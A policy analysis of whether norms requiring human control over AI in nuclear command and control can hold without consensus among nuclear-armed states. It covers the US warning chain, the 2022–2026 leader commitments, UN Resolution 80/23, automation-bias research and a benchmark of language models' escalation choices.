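# Can norms on AI in nuclear decision-making last without political consensus?

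## Nuclear command, AI and the question of order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform a country's leaders, and transmit and carry out orders about nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises only the first five as nuclear-weapon states.

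Several of these governments are replacing old NC3 equipment and weighing how much artificial intelligence (AI) to build into the new systems. Several have also promised human control over the launch decision, meaning that people, not software, will choose whether to use nuclear weapons. Governments differ on how much of the surrounding work, such as gathering information for the decision and carrying it out, human control also covers. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control in Resolution 80/23, which is non-binding and which no nuclear-armed state voted for. A rule is beginning to form, but there is no agreement on what it means, where to negotiate it or how to check compliance. Without some idea of how a nuclear order comes about, it is hard to judge whether such a rule can last.

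### From the sensor to the crew

The United States has published more about its nuclear command system than any other nuclear-armed state. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. These must meet a requirement that Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order.

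If a missile left a silo in Russia, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground-based radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland would then track it through the middle of its flight. Software already sorts these signals. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how the system automatically generates an alert once the data cross a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path. Newer AI could do more of the sorting. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the example of software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, which should reduce false tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared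 signatures of earlier ones, or flag unusual readings that point to a broken sensor.

American practice is to confirm an alert with two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. The official term is "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Officers at command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, then check the alert against whatever other information they have. AI could be used at this step for data fusion, the merging of many streams into one picture. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a tool of this sort. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, it should merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence, and display the result within five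 seconds, preferably two, with a confidence score on each alert. The unit wants a design that can feed either an analyst or a fully automated workflow. The tool is for missile defence, and Peck does not describe it as part of NC3, but it suggests what fusion for nuclear warning might look like.

If the warning survives these checks, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. Only the president can authorise nuclear use, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile would take around 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Some analysts estimate that after allowing for detection, the conference and transmission of the order, the president has less than ten minutes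 to decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads land. The president can also wait, since missiles on US submarines might well survive the attack.

The president chooses among prepared plans in a satchel that an aide carries or, if time permits, asks for a new plan from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. AI could support this decision. Saltini and colleagues expect software that proposes courses of action within moments and re-ranks targets as intelligence comes in. A human would still formally make the launch decision, but such software could strongly influence it, because a leader with eight minutes will probably not look far beyond the options at the top of the list.

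The president gives the order by using personal identification codes from a card and transmitting the choice to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Once a human has decided, pre-programmed software can already compose the authenticated message. The message goes to missile silos, bombers and submarines by several routes. These include very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, and relay aircraft, which can take over if an attack destroys the ground stations. AI could find working routes through a damaged or jammed network faster than people.

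The crews then prepare and launch the weapons. Software has helped with missile targeting and guidance since the Cold War, but people still carry out the steps between the leader's decision and the launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports no known arrangement in which a leader's button ignites the engines directly, and no serious proposal to hand the launch decision to a computer. At the other extreme, staff at nuclear commands almost certainly write reports with auto-complete, an uncontroversial use. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes and would use AI for warning, planning and advice.

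Other countries arrange nuclear command differently. China has a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, so it can adopt new technology faster. The term NC3 there refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems. India and Pakistan put authority in councils under their prime ministers and keep command posts close to the political centre, which raises worries about single points of failure.

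### What AI means here, and what governments have disclosed

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, dates the use of automation and AI in nuclear operations back decades, and a rule about "AI" has to specify which kind it covers. In the older, rule-based kind, programmers write out the instructions. Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that such a system gives consistent, replicable results. It handles predictable inputs well but unforeseen situations badly.

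Most of the present argument is about machine learning. A machine-learning system adjusts a large set of internal numbers, its parameters, until they capture the patterns in its training data, and then applies them to new inputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are very large systems of this kind. Engineers don't write the rules these models follow and can seldom trace why a given input led to a given output.

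Outsiders can mostly only guess how far this newer kind has entered NC3. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no public information on how any specific country uses AI for any specific nuclear command task. American officials have described their intentions. In 2024 STRATCOM said it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", and a year later its commander called AI central to modernising NC3. His successor, Richard Correll, said in 2026 that AI would not replace humans for key decisions and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

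Analysts read these signs differently. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration has begun, citing agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear-weapons laboratories. Those agreements cover research and risk testing, so they are weak evidence about command systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, describe nuclear uses as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The two accounts were written a year apart, and both could be right if integration has started in peripheral functions.

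There is even less evidence about other countries. For *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) brought together experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. She found that all five states see value in AI for early detection, situational awareness and decision support, and stress human oversight. She could not tell how far they meant the same thing by "human oversight". Her project did not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

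### Hopes, fears and the false alarm of 1983

Much of the debate about these uses concerns strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces quickly. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, call the first condition crisis stability and the second arms race stability. AI could affect both even if only humans give orders. For example, if one state used AI and better sensors to find another's submarines, the second state would have reason to fear for its ability to retaliate, and might arm faster or plan to fire earlier.

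The main hope for AI in nuclear command is earlier and better warning. Satellites and radars produce more data than analysts can work through in a crisis. If software resolved an ambiguous signal in seconds, the leader would gain the minutes that analysts now spend on it. Messmer argues that longer decision times could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Software that recognised a faulty sensor would also help, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

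The opposing fear is that the software will be wrong, by reporting an attack that is not happening or missing one that is. Learning systems need examples, but there have been very few nuclear crises, and the plentiful data from peacetime do not reflect crisis conditions. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, adds that models can confidently produce false outputs, and that operators under time pressure cannot easily check an output when they cannot follow how it was produced. Models have improved a good deal since she wrote, and some of these faults may shrink further. The shortage of crisis data is harder to fix, because better engineering cannot add to the historical record.

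An adversary could also skew a system's advice by corrupting its training data, and the system's opacity would help hide the damage. Faster analysis may not leave more time for thought. Rivals who see a faster opponent may adopt a launch-on-warning posture, firing on the report of an attack before any warhead has landed, and the machines may work too quickly for their operators to do more than watch.

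The standard example of human judgement in this setting is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In September 1983 he was on duty when a partly automated early-warning system reported five American intercontinental missiles heading for the Soviet Union. An American attack with only five missiles made little sense to him, and he knew the system was new and barely tested, so he judged the alert false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. His superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

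Petrov relied on knowledge that was not in the sensor data. An American incident of November 1979 is a clearer example of why such knowledge matters. Someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer, which then displayed what a real attack would look like. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for an attack, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. Designers could give an AI wider information, however, as the Defense Innovation Unit intends to do with its intelligence reports. One officer's good call is also weak evidence of how often officers in his place would get it right. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suspects that people who speak of a "human in the loop" have someone like Petrov in mind,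 and he doubts that the presence of a human removes the danger. An officer whose every source has passed through the same software may lack the independent reasons Petrov had to distrust the machine, and people tend to defer to computers anyway, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

### Norms and the forms they take

Governments want a rule because of these risks. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. A baseline is a first, minimal statement of a norm that its supporters intend to make more precise or binding later. "Humans decide on nuclear use" is a baseline because it does not specify what counts as deciding.

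A stability framework is wider than a norm. It combines declared rules, confidence-building measures and technical standards to preserve strategic stability. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists some of these parts as nuclear risk reduction measures, including crisis hotlines, notice of missile launches and other exchanges less formal than arms control. A norm on AI could be part of such a framework or stand alone.

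Political consensus means agreement among the states that matter to a norm. Its strength depends on how many states agree, whether they include those the norm is meant to bind, and how long the agreement holds. Consensus can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Resolution 80/23 received a majority of the votes but no support from any nuclear-armed state. The November 2024 statement on human control by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had the support of only two governments, both of which have nuclear weapons.

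Those two texts also differ in legal form, though people often speak of any such text as a treaty. A unilateral policy creates the weakest commitment to other countries. When the United States wrote a human role into its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it was directing its own officials. A later administration can change that direction, and other governments ordinarily have no legal claim if it does. Congress added a policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards to a defence act for 2025, which makes the policy harder to reverse quietly at home but creates no commitment to Russia or China.

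A joint statement commits governments politically but not legally, so a government that breaks it loses trust and damages its reputation. Examples include the Biden–Xi statement and the working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to an NPT conference in 2022. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) also describes non-binding texts backed by more countries, such as the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI, which more than 60 countries endorsed.

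General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. They record what a majority of the world's governments want, and diplomats can cite them for years, but they do not legally bind even the states that vote in favour. A resolution that "demands" something is no more binding than one that "encourages" it.

A ratified treaty is binding law only for the states that join it, and signing is not enough to join. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) explains that in the United States, the executive negotiates a treaty and the Senate then considers whether to give its advice and consent to ratification. Treaties can also end, as New START did in February 2026, when its limits on American and Russian strategic forces expired. By contrast, Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework for AI that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the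 loop.

### The question of order

The commitments made so far are therefore all of the lighter kinds, and the states that made them disagree on what they cover. One option is to set a baseline rule on AI in nuclear decision-making now, with whichever governments will support it, and leave definitions, checks and the missing signatures for later. The other is to get the nuclear-armed states to agree first on what they would accept, and write the rule from that. A rule set before they agree may fail to bind the only states able to break it. If the rule waits for their agreement, those states may by then have built and come to depend on the systems it was supposed to limit.

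## What human control means in the commitments made so far

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that have promised "in some form" to keep humans in charge of nuclear use. But Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments readily disavow letting machines make launch decisions but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Both findings can be true because the best-known promises appear in a working paper, a summit readout and a minister's television remarks. The wording of these promises also varies more than the count of seven suggests.

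### The formulas of 2022 and 2024

The broadest of these promises is in the working paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to the NPT conference in 2022. The three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing ..." on nuclear use (quoted in Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). "Informing" covers steps before the decision, such as judging whether a radar track is a missile, and "executing" covers steps after it, such as transmitting the order. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review used much the same language for the president's decisions to begin and end nuclear use.

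Shanahan points out that the working paper does not mention AI. This makes it broader, since it applies to forty-year-old switching logic as much as to a language model. But it covers only "critical" actions, and each government can judge for itself which actions those are, so one that wanted to automate a step could call it routine.

The US State Department included the formula, as a best practice, in the original draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding guidelines for other governments to endorse. Shanahan notes that the final version omits the formula and does not mention nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the formula but credits the policy only to France and Britain. Both omissions make it harder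 to treat the 2022 wording as a settled American position, though neither proves that Washington has abandoned the formula.

Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that their countries must "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence follows a passage on the risks of AI, which gives it its context. The commitment covers the decision but not the information that goes into it or the steps that carry it out.

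Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China also put the idea on record in its official summary of the meeting, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

Commentators tend to broaden the commitments when they paraphrase them. Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, treats the Lima agreement as evidence of a consensus on human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of launches, but the readout does not mention execution. A Chinese planner could therefore automate part of the transmission of orders and still comply with the agreement Xi affirmed, though not with Shanahan's version of it.

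### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi reached two further understandings with Biden's successor, Donald Trump, in the autumn of 2026. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as a way to discuss such incidents and the related risks and benefits. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave little detail. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and planned a dialogue on AI for November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

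The incident channel gives officials a way to talk after something has gone wrong, but it sets no rule about who decides on the use of force. It could still matter in a nuclear crisis. If an American AI system did something that looked to Beijing like preparation for an attack, Chinese officials could use the channel to ask about it. It is unclear whether a fault inside NC3 would count as an "AI-related incident," and a government might well hesitate to tell a rival that its own warning system had failed.

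The November understanding concerns who decides. It is known only from the account of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

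These versions differ in scope, as one covers any military decision and the others cover only major actions or the launch of major operations. Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than "control" because a person who only presses a confirmation button is involved. He did not name nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would be a major military operation on any reading.

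The term "super intelligence" adds uncertainty. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the administration means AI in general, only the wording has changed. But if the term is taken literally, a rule about super intelligence would exempt most of the software that a nuclear command would buy.

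There is no sign of a written text or of Chinese confirmation, and the Reuters report cites neither. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) relays the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's account of the meeting between Trump and Xi, and mentions Taiwan and trade but not AI.

The three-way declaration that Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued on the same day cannot serve as the text either, because it does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints it as four numbered points, on UN reform, petroleum products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. In the last of these, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) adds that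 the declaration sets out no steps for managing those risks.

As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). For now, the understanding is an American account of a conversation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put it in writing. Until they do, the 2024 statement is the firmer commitment, because both countries included it in their own summaries within days.

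### Three scopes

According to Shanahan, American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Force management covers the assignment, maintenance and supply of the weapons. Planning prepares the options, and situation monitoring collects and assesses information about forces, targets and events. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation over whether to use the weapons. Force direction carries out the decision. These functions give a rough measure of how much of the work each commitment puts under human control.

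| Scope | What people must control | Who has committed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch decision alone | The choice to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China in 2024, and again in 2026 if Bessent's account is right |
| Informing and executing | That choice, plus the critical steps that lead up to it or carry it out | The United States, Britain and France in 2022 |
| Whole of NC3 | All the systems for command, control and communications | No nuclear-armed state; the General Assembly demanded it in Resolution 80/23 |

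The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. Even the launch decision has no clear limits, because American doctrine counts consultation as part of decision-making. Software that drafts the briefing the president hears in the emergency conference is therefore arguably part of the decision. Bessent's version also fits the top row only for nuclear weapons, because it covers the start of any kind of operation, though not the work around it.

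Jensen and colleagues include Russia, India and Pakistan among the seven states that have promised human control, but give no wording for any of the three. The promises might mean only that a leader gives the final order, or also that people will do the work of warning and transmission. Russia could have been more specific in Shenzhen, where Putin joined two other leaders in a declaration on nuclear risk that did not mention AI.

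Hardly anyone wants machines to make launch decisions, so governments give up very little by promising human control of that decision alone, and rival governments have made that promise. The 2022 formula covers systems that militaries do want to automate, and only three governments, all allies, have endorsed it.

### Four hard cases

Software could discard most infrared detections as noise and pass on only those it rates as likely missiles. A commitment that covers only the launch decision permits this without limit, since a leader still decides whether to launch. Whether the 2022 formula permits it depends on what "involvement" requires. American warning software already raises alerts automatically once the data cross a threshold, so the three governments presumably did not mean that a person must look at every signal. They probably meant that an officer reviews each alert before it goes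 further. Such a review deals with false alarms better than with missed attacks, because an officer cannot review an alert that the software never raised.

People exercise some of their control over such a filter long before any crisis. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), a study of decisions to go to war, draws attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and mediate between its developers and its users. An integrator who helps choose the filter's threshold influences every later warning. Human control over the whole of NC3 would presumably include testing and auditing that choice. The 2022 formula might include it too if a government counted setting a threshold as an action "critical to informing" the decision, but no signatory has said that it does.

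In another case, a leader has six minutes to decide and approves a strike option that a machine recommends. All the commitments appear to permit this. A human makes the choice, and if officers have reviewed the options, people are also involved in the informing steps. Müller and colleagues distinguish this kind of support from simpler uses of AI. At the low level, a system picks out vehicles in an image, and at the medium level, it finds patterns in enemy movements. At the high level, it presents scenarios and may recommend courses of action, which is the work of senior analysts.

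They add that advice at this level is very hard to prove wrong. A navy learns that its codes have failed when the enemy acts on its messages, but a government that strikes first on a machine's reading of enemy troop movements can never find out what would have happened otherwise. The leader with six minutes therefore cannot rely on the adviser's track record, because there is no good way to compile one. Leaders do not always have so little time, however, and human control over the decision means a good deal more when they have days. Shanahan notes that they may have only minutes when they must choose whether to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other crises.

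Perimeter, the Russian system that Western writers call the "Dead Hand", raises the question of when a human decides. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) describes how the Soviet Union put it on duty in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Senior commanders would switch it on in a crisis. The system would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version with no crew but rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Outsiders do not know how much of the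 original design remains.

With its crew in place, Perimeter arguably satisfies a rule about the launch decision alone, since people switch the system on and other people fire the rockets. But the crew would know little beyond the machine's report that bombs had gone off and that Moscow was silent, and they would have almost no way to check it. If Russia removed the crew, it could still argue that the commanders had made the decision when they activated the system, because the phrase "human control over the decision" does not specify whether a decision made in advance counts. The 2022 formula, which Russia has not accepted, would be harder to satisfy because sensors inform the decision and rockets largely execute it. That formula also has the advantage of not mentioning AI. Perimeter as Hoffman describes it ran on fixed rules, so a norm about machine learning would not cover it.

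The last case is a conventional war in which AI helps to choose targets. The target list might include a radar that also warns of nuclear attack, or a mobile launcher that can carry conventional or nuclear missiles. Destroying either could persuade the other side that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. None of the nuclear commitments applies, because the attacker has not used a nuclear weapon or made a decision about using one. Even a rule for all of NC3 would cover only the attacker's own nuclear command systems, and the targeting software belongs to its conventional forces. Only the understanding that Bessent described might apply, since it covers major military operations of any kind. But a human could satisfy it by approving the operation as a whole, whatever the software had put on the target list.

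Shanahan thinks this indirect influence deserves more attention than machine launch, and warns that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are told. The boundary of the nuclear system is also hard to define. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. He considers the boundary even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

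### What a second alarm is worth

A government could keep all these promises while giving its leader only one source of information. The calculation below uses invented figures to show how much that matters.

Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A satellite system raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and it detects 99% of real attacks. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack, which the satellites would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An officer who sees an alarm and knows nothing else should therefore put the chance of a real attack at about 1 in 100. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

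(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

Now a radar with the same error rates also raises an alarm. It works on different physical principles, so its mistakes are independent of the satellites'. The radar would confirm 99% of real attacks but only 1 in 10,000 of the satellites' false alarms, so its alarm is 9,900 times as likely in an attack as without one. Multiplying the earlier odds, about 0.0099 to 1, by 9,900 gives odds of 98 to 1, or a 99% chance of attack. This is why the United States confirms an alert with both infrared and radar.

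If the second alarm comes instead from a program that reanalyses the satellites' data in the same way, it will go off every time the satellites give a false alarm. It adds no evidence, so the chance of an attack stays at 1%, though the officer may still see two confirmations on the screen.

Two real systems might share some but not all of their faults, for instance because the same software processes data from both. Even a small overlap makes two alarms much weaker evidence of an attack. If the radar repeats 1 in 100 of the satellites' false alarms, two alarms together mean a roughly even chance of attack, not 99%. If it repeats 1 in 10, the chance is about 9%.

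By the same arithmetic, an AI filter that cut the satellites' false alarms from 1 day in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, without missing more attacks, would raise the probability that a single alarm signals a real attack from 1% to about 50%. This large gain is a reason not to oppose all automation in early warning. But it would be dangerous to achieve it by merging sources that used to be separate.

The starting estimate matters too. If a crisis leads an officer to put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, one satellite alarm raises it to about 91%. Petrov's starting estimate did not come from the satellites. An officer who learns about the political situation from the same software that raised the alarm can make the final decision without any independent information.

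### Whether people correct machines

Independent information helps only if people use it. Psychologists have studied whether they do for decades, mostly outside nuclear command. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put 80 students through a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect, and all had gauges that were always right. Students using the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students using the aid followed it about two-thirds of the time. In early warning, the corresponding errors would be missing an attack that the software missed and accepting one that it falsely reported. The students had less training and less at stake than a warning crew, but they often did not use a correct second source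 that was in front of them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with a security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and describing the aid as highly competent also made a difference. This suggests that training could reduce over-trust, but that a short course might increase it.

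The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. They could also look at the aircraft for themselves. A warning officer cannot see the missile and depends on instruments, which should make it harder to overrule the machine. But an officer who knows that a mistake could start a nuclear war has a far stronger motive to doubt an alarm.

Some evidence comes from trained crews in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified the aircraft as missiles. Three airmen died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. The crews were under real pressure, but they had seconds to act and appeared to be the targets themselves.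 We can also learn little from two accidents about how often crews correct such a system, since corrected errors seldom make the news.

Research on language models examines the quality of the advice that people would have to correct. Jensen and colleagues built the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the company Scale AI. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on crisis escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and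 threatening or using nuclear force.

Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers. The share of answers that chose to threaten nuclear use ranged from 8% to 22% across models. Averaged over all eight models, the share that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different doctrines and some of the variation may be good strategy. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly in three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

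The instability of the models' answers bears most directly on human control. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model's five answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff officer who asks once sees a single confident recommendation and cannot tell that another run might have given a different one. Asking five times would expose the disagreement, but five matching answers would not be five independent opinions, because they come from the same model, just as reanalysing one satellite's data does not provide a second sensor. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

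The benchmark has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether a general or a diplomat would have been steadier or more restrained. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it had no nuclear options, so it is weak evidence about nuclear choices. The format was also artificial, since a model answered one multiple-choice question in English and could not ask for more intelligence, consult an ally or attach conditions. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. The results apply only to the versions tested, which newer models have since overtaken. A military would also add its own instructions, documents and tools to any model it used.

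Neither the experiments nor the benchmark tests a trained officer using a model and a warning display under time pressure. They therefore cannot show how often a real command would catch a bad recommendation or wrongly overrule a good one. Jensen and colleagues list studies of people working with models among the next steps. Armed forces could run such tests in their own exercises, where they have the right people and equipment. Shanahan wants them to, but warns that no current simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

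## Who has agreed, who has refused and why

In December 2025, 118 governments voted in the General Assembly to demand human control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and none of them has nuclear weapons. The demand has broad support, but none from the states it is meant to bind. It takes longer to find out whether agreement outlasts a change of government. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because Russia and China have had the same leaders since the subject first came up.

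### What Resolution 80/23 contains

Mexico began consulting other governments on a text in July 2025 and introduced the draft on 30 October in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Mexican delegate said the draft would cost nothing and set up no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. The General Assembly lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. All six sponsors belong to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from having nuclear weapons and which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

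The UN General Assembly's resolution has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 for as long as nuclear weapons exist. This covers all such systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it would apply to Perimeter's fixed rules as well as to a language model. The Assembly does not define control or oversight, or explain how they differ.

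In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies on NC3 systems that use AI. The policies should affirm that these systems will stay under human control and oversight and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments should also explain how they put the policies into practice, but this reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so they may withhold whatever they consider secret. If "nuclear-weapon states" has its NPT meaning here, paragraph 2 does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

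In paragraph 3, the Assembly stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control, which amounts to admitting that governments do not yet agree on what human control means. It mentions existing disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty members and regional forums as places for this work, without choosing one. Paragraph 4, the only one the Assembly could carry out by itself, puts the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

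### How broad the support is

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The yes votes came from 61% of the UN's 193 members, and 22 members did not vote. The First Committee had approved the draft a month earlier by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic were the only non-nuclear states to vote no in the Assembly, and the Central African Republic had not voted no in the committee.

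The AI resolution met much less opposition than another resolution the Assembly passed that day, its annual text in support of the ban treaty. That one passed by 119 to 45, with almost the same number in favour but five times as many against. At least 36 governments that voted against the ban treaty resolution therefore did not vote against human control. Japan, for example, relies on American nuclear protection and voted against the ban treaty resolution, but it only abstained on the AI text and offered to keep talking to Mexico about it.

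The supporters did not all understand the resolution in the same way, however. Australia said before the vote that it sent a signal about human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is much narrower than control over all of NC3. Zimbabwe read it as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control" of the weapons themselves, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted yes but complained that the text did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field, or describe the follow-up work in enough detail. These three governments could well disagree about whether the officer who reviews alerts from a warning filter provides enough human control.

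Switzerland also abstained in a separate vote on a preamble paragraph listing technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunction, intrusion and hallucination. In its view, the paragraph confused general digital risks with risks specific to AI and might overstate the chance that an AI error would directly cause a nuclear incident.

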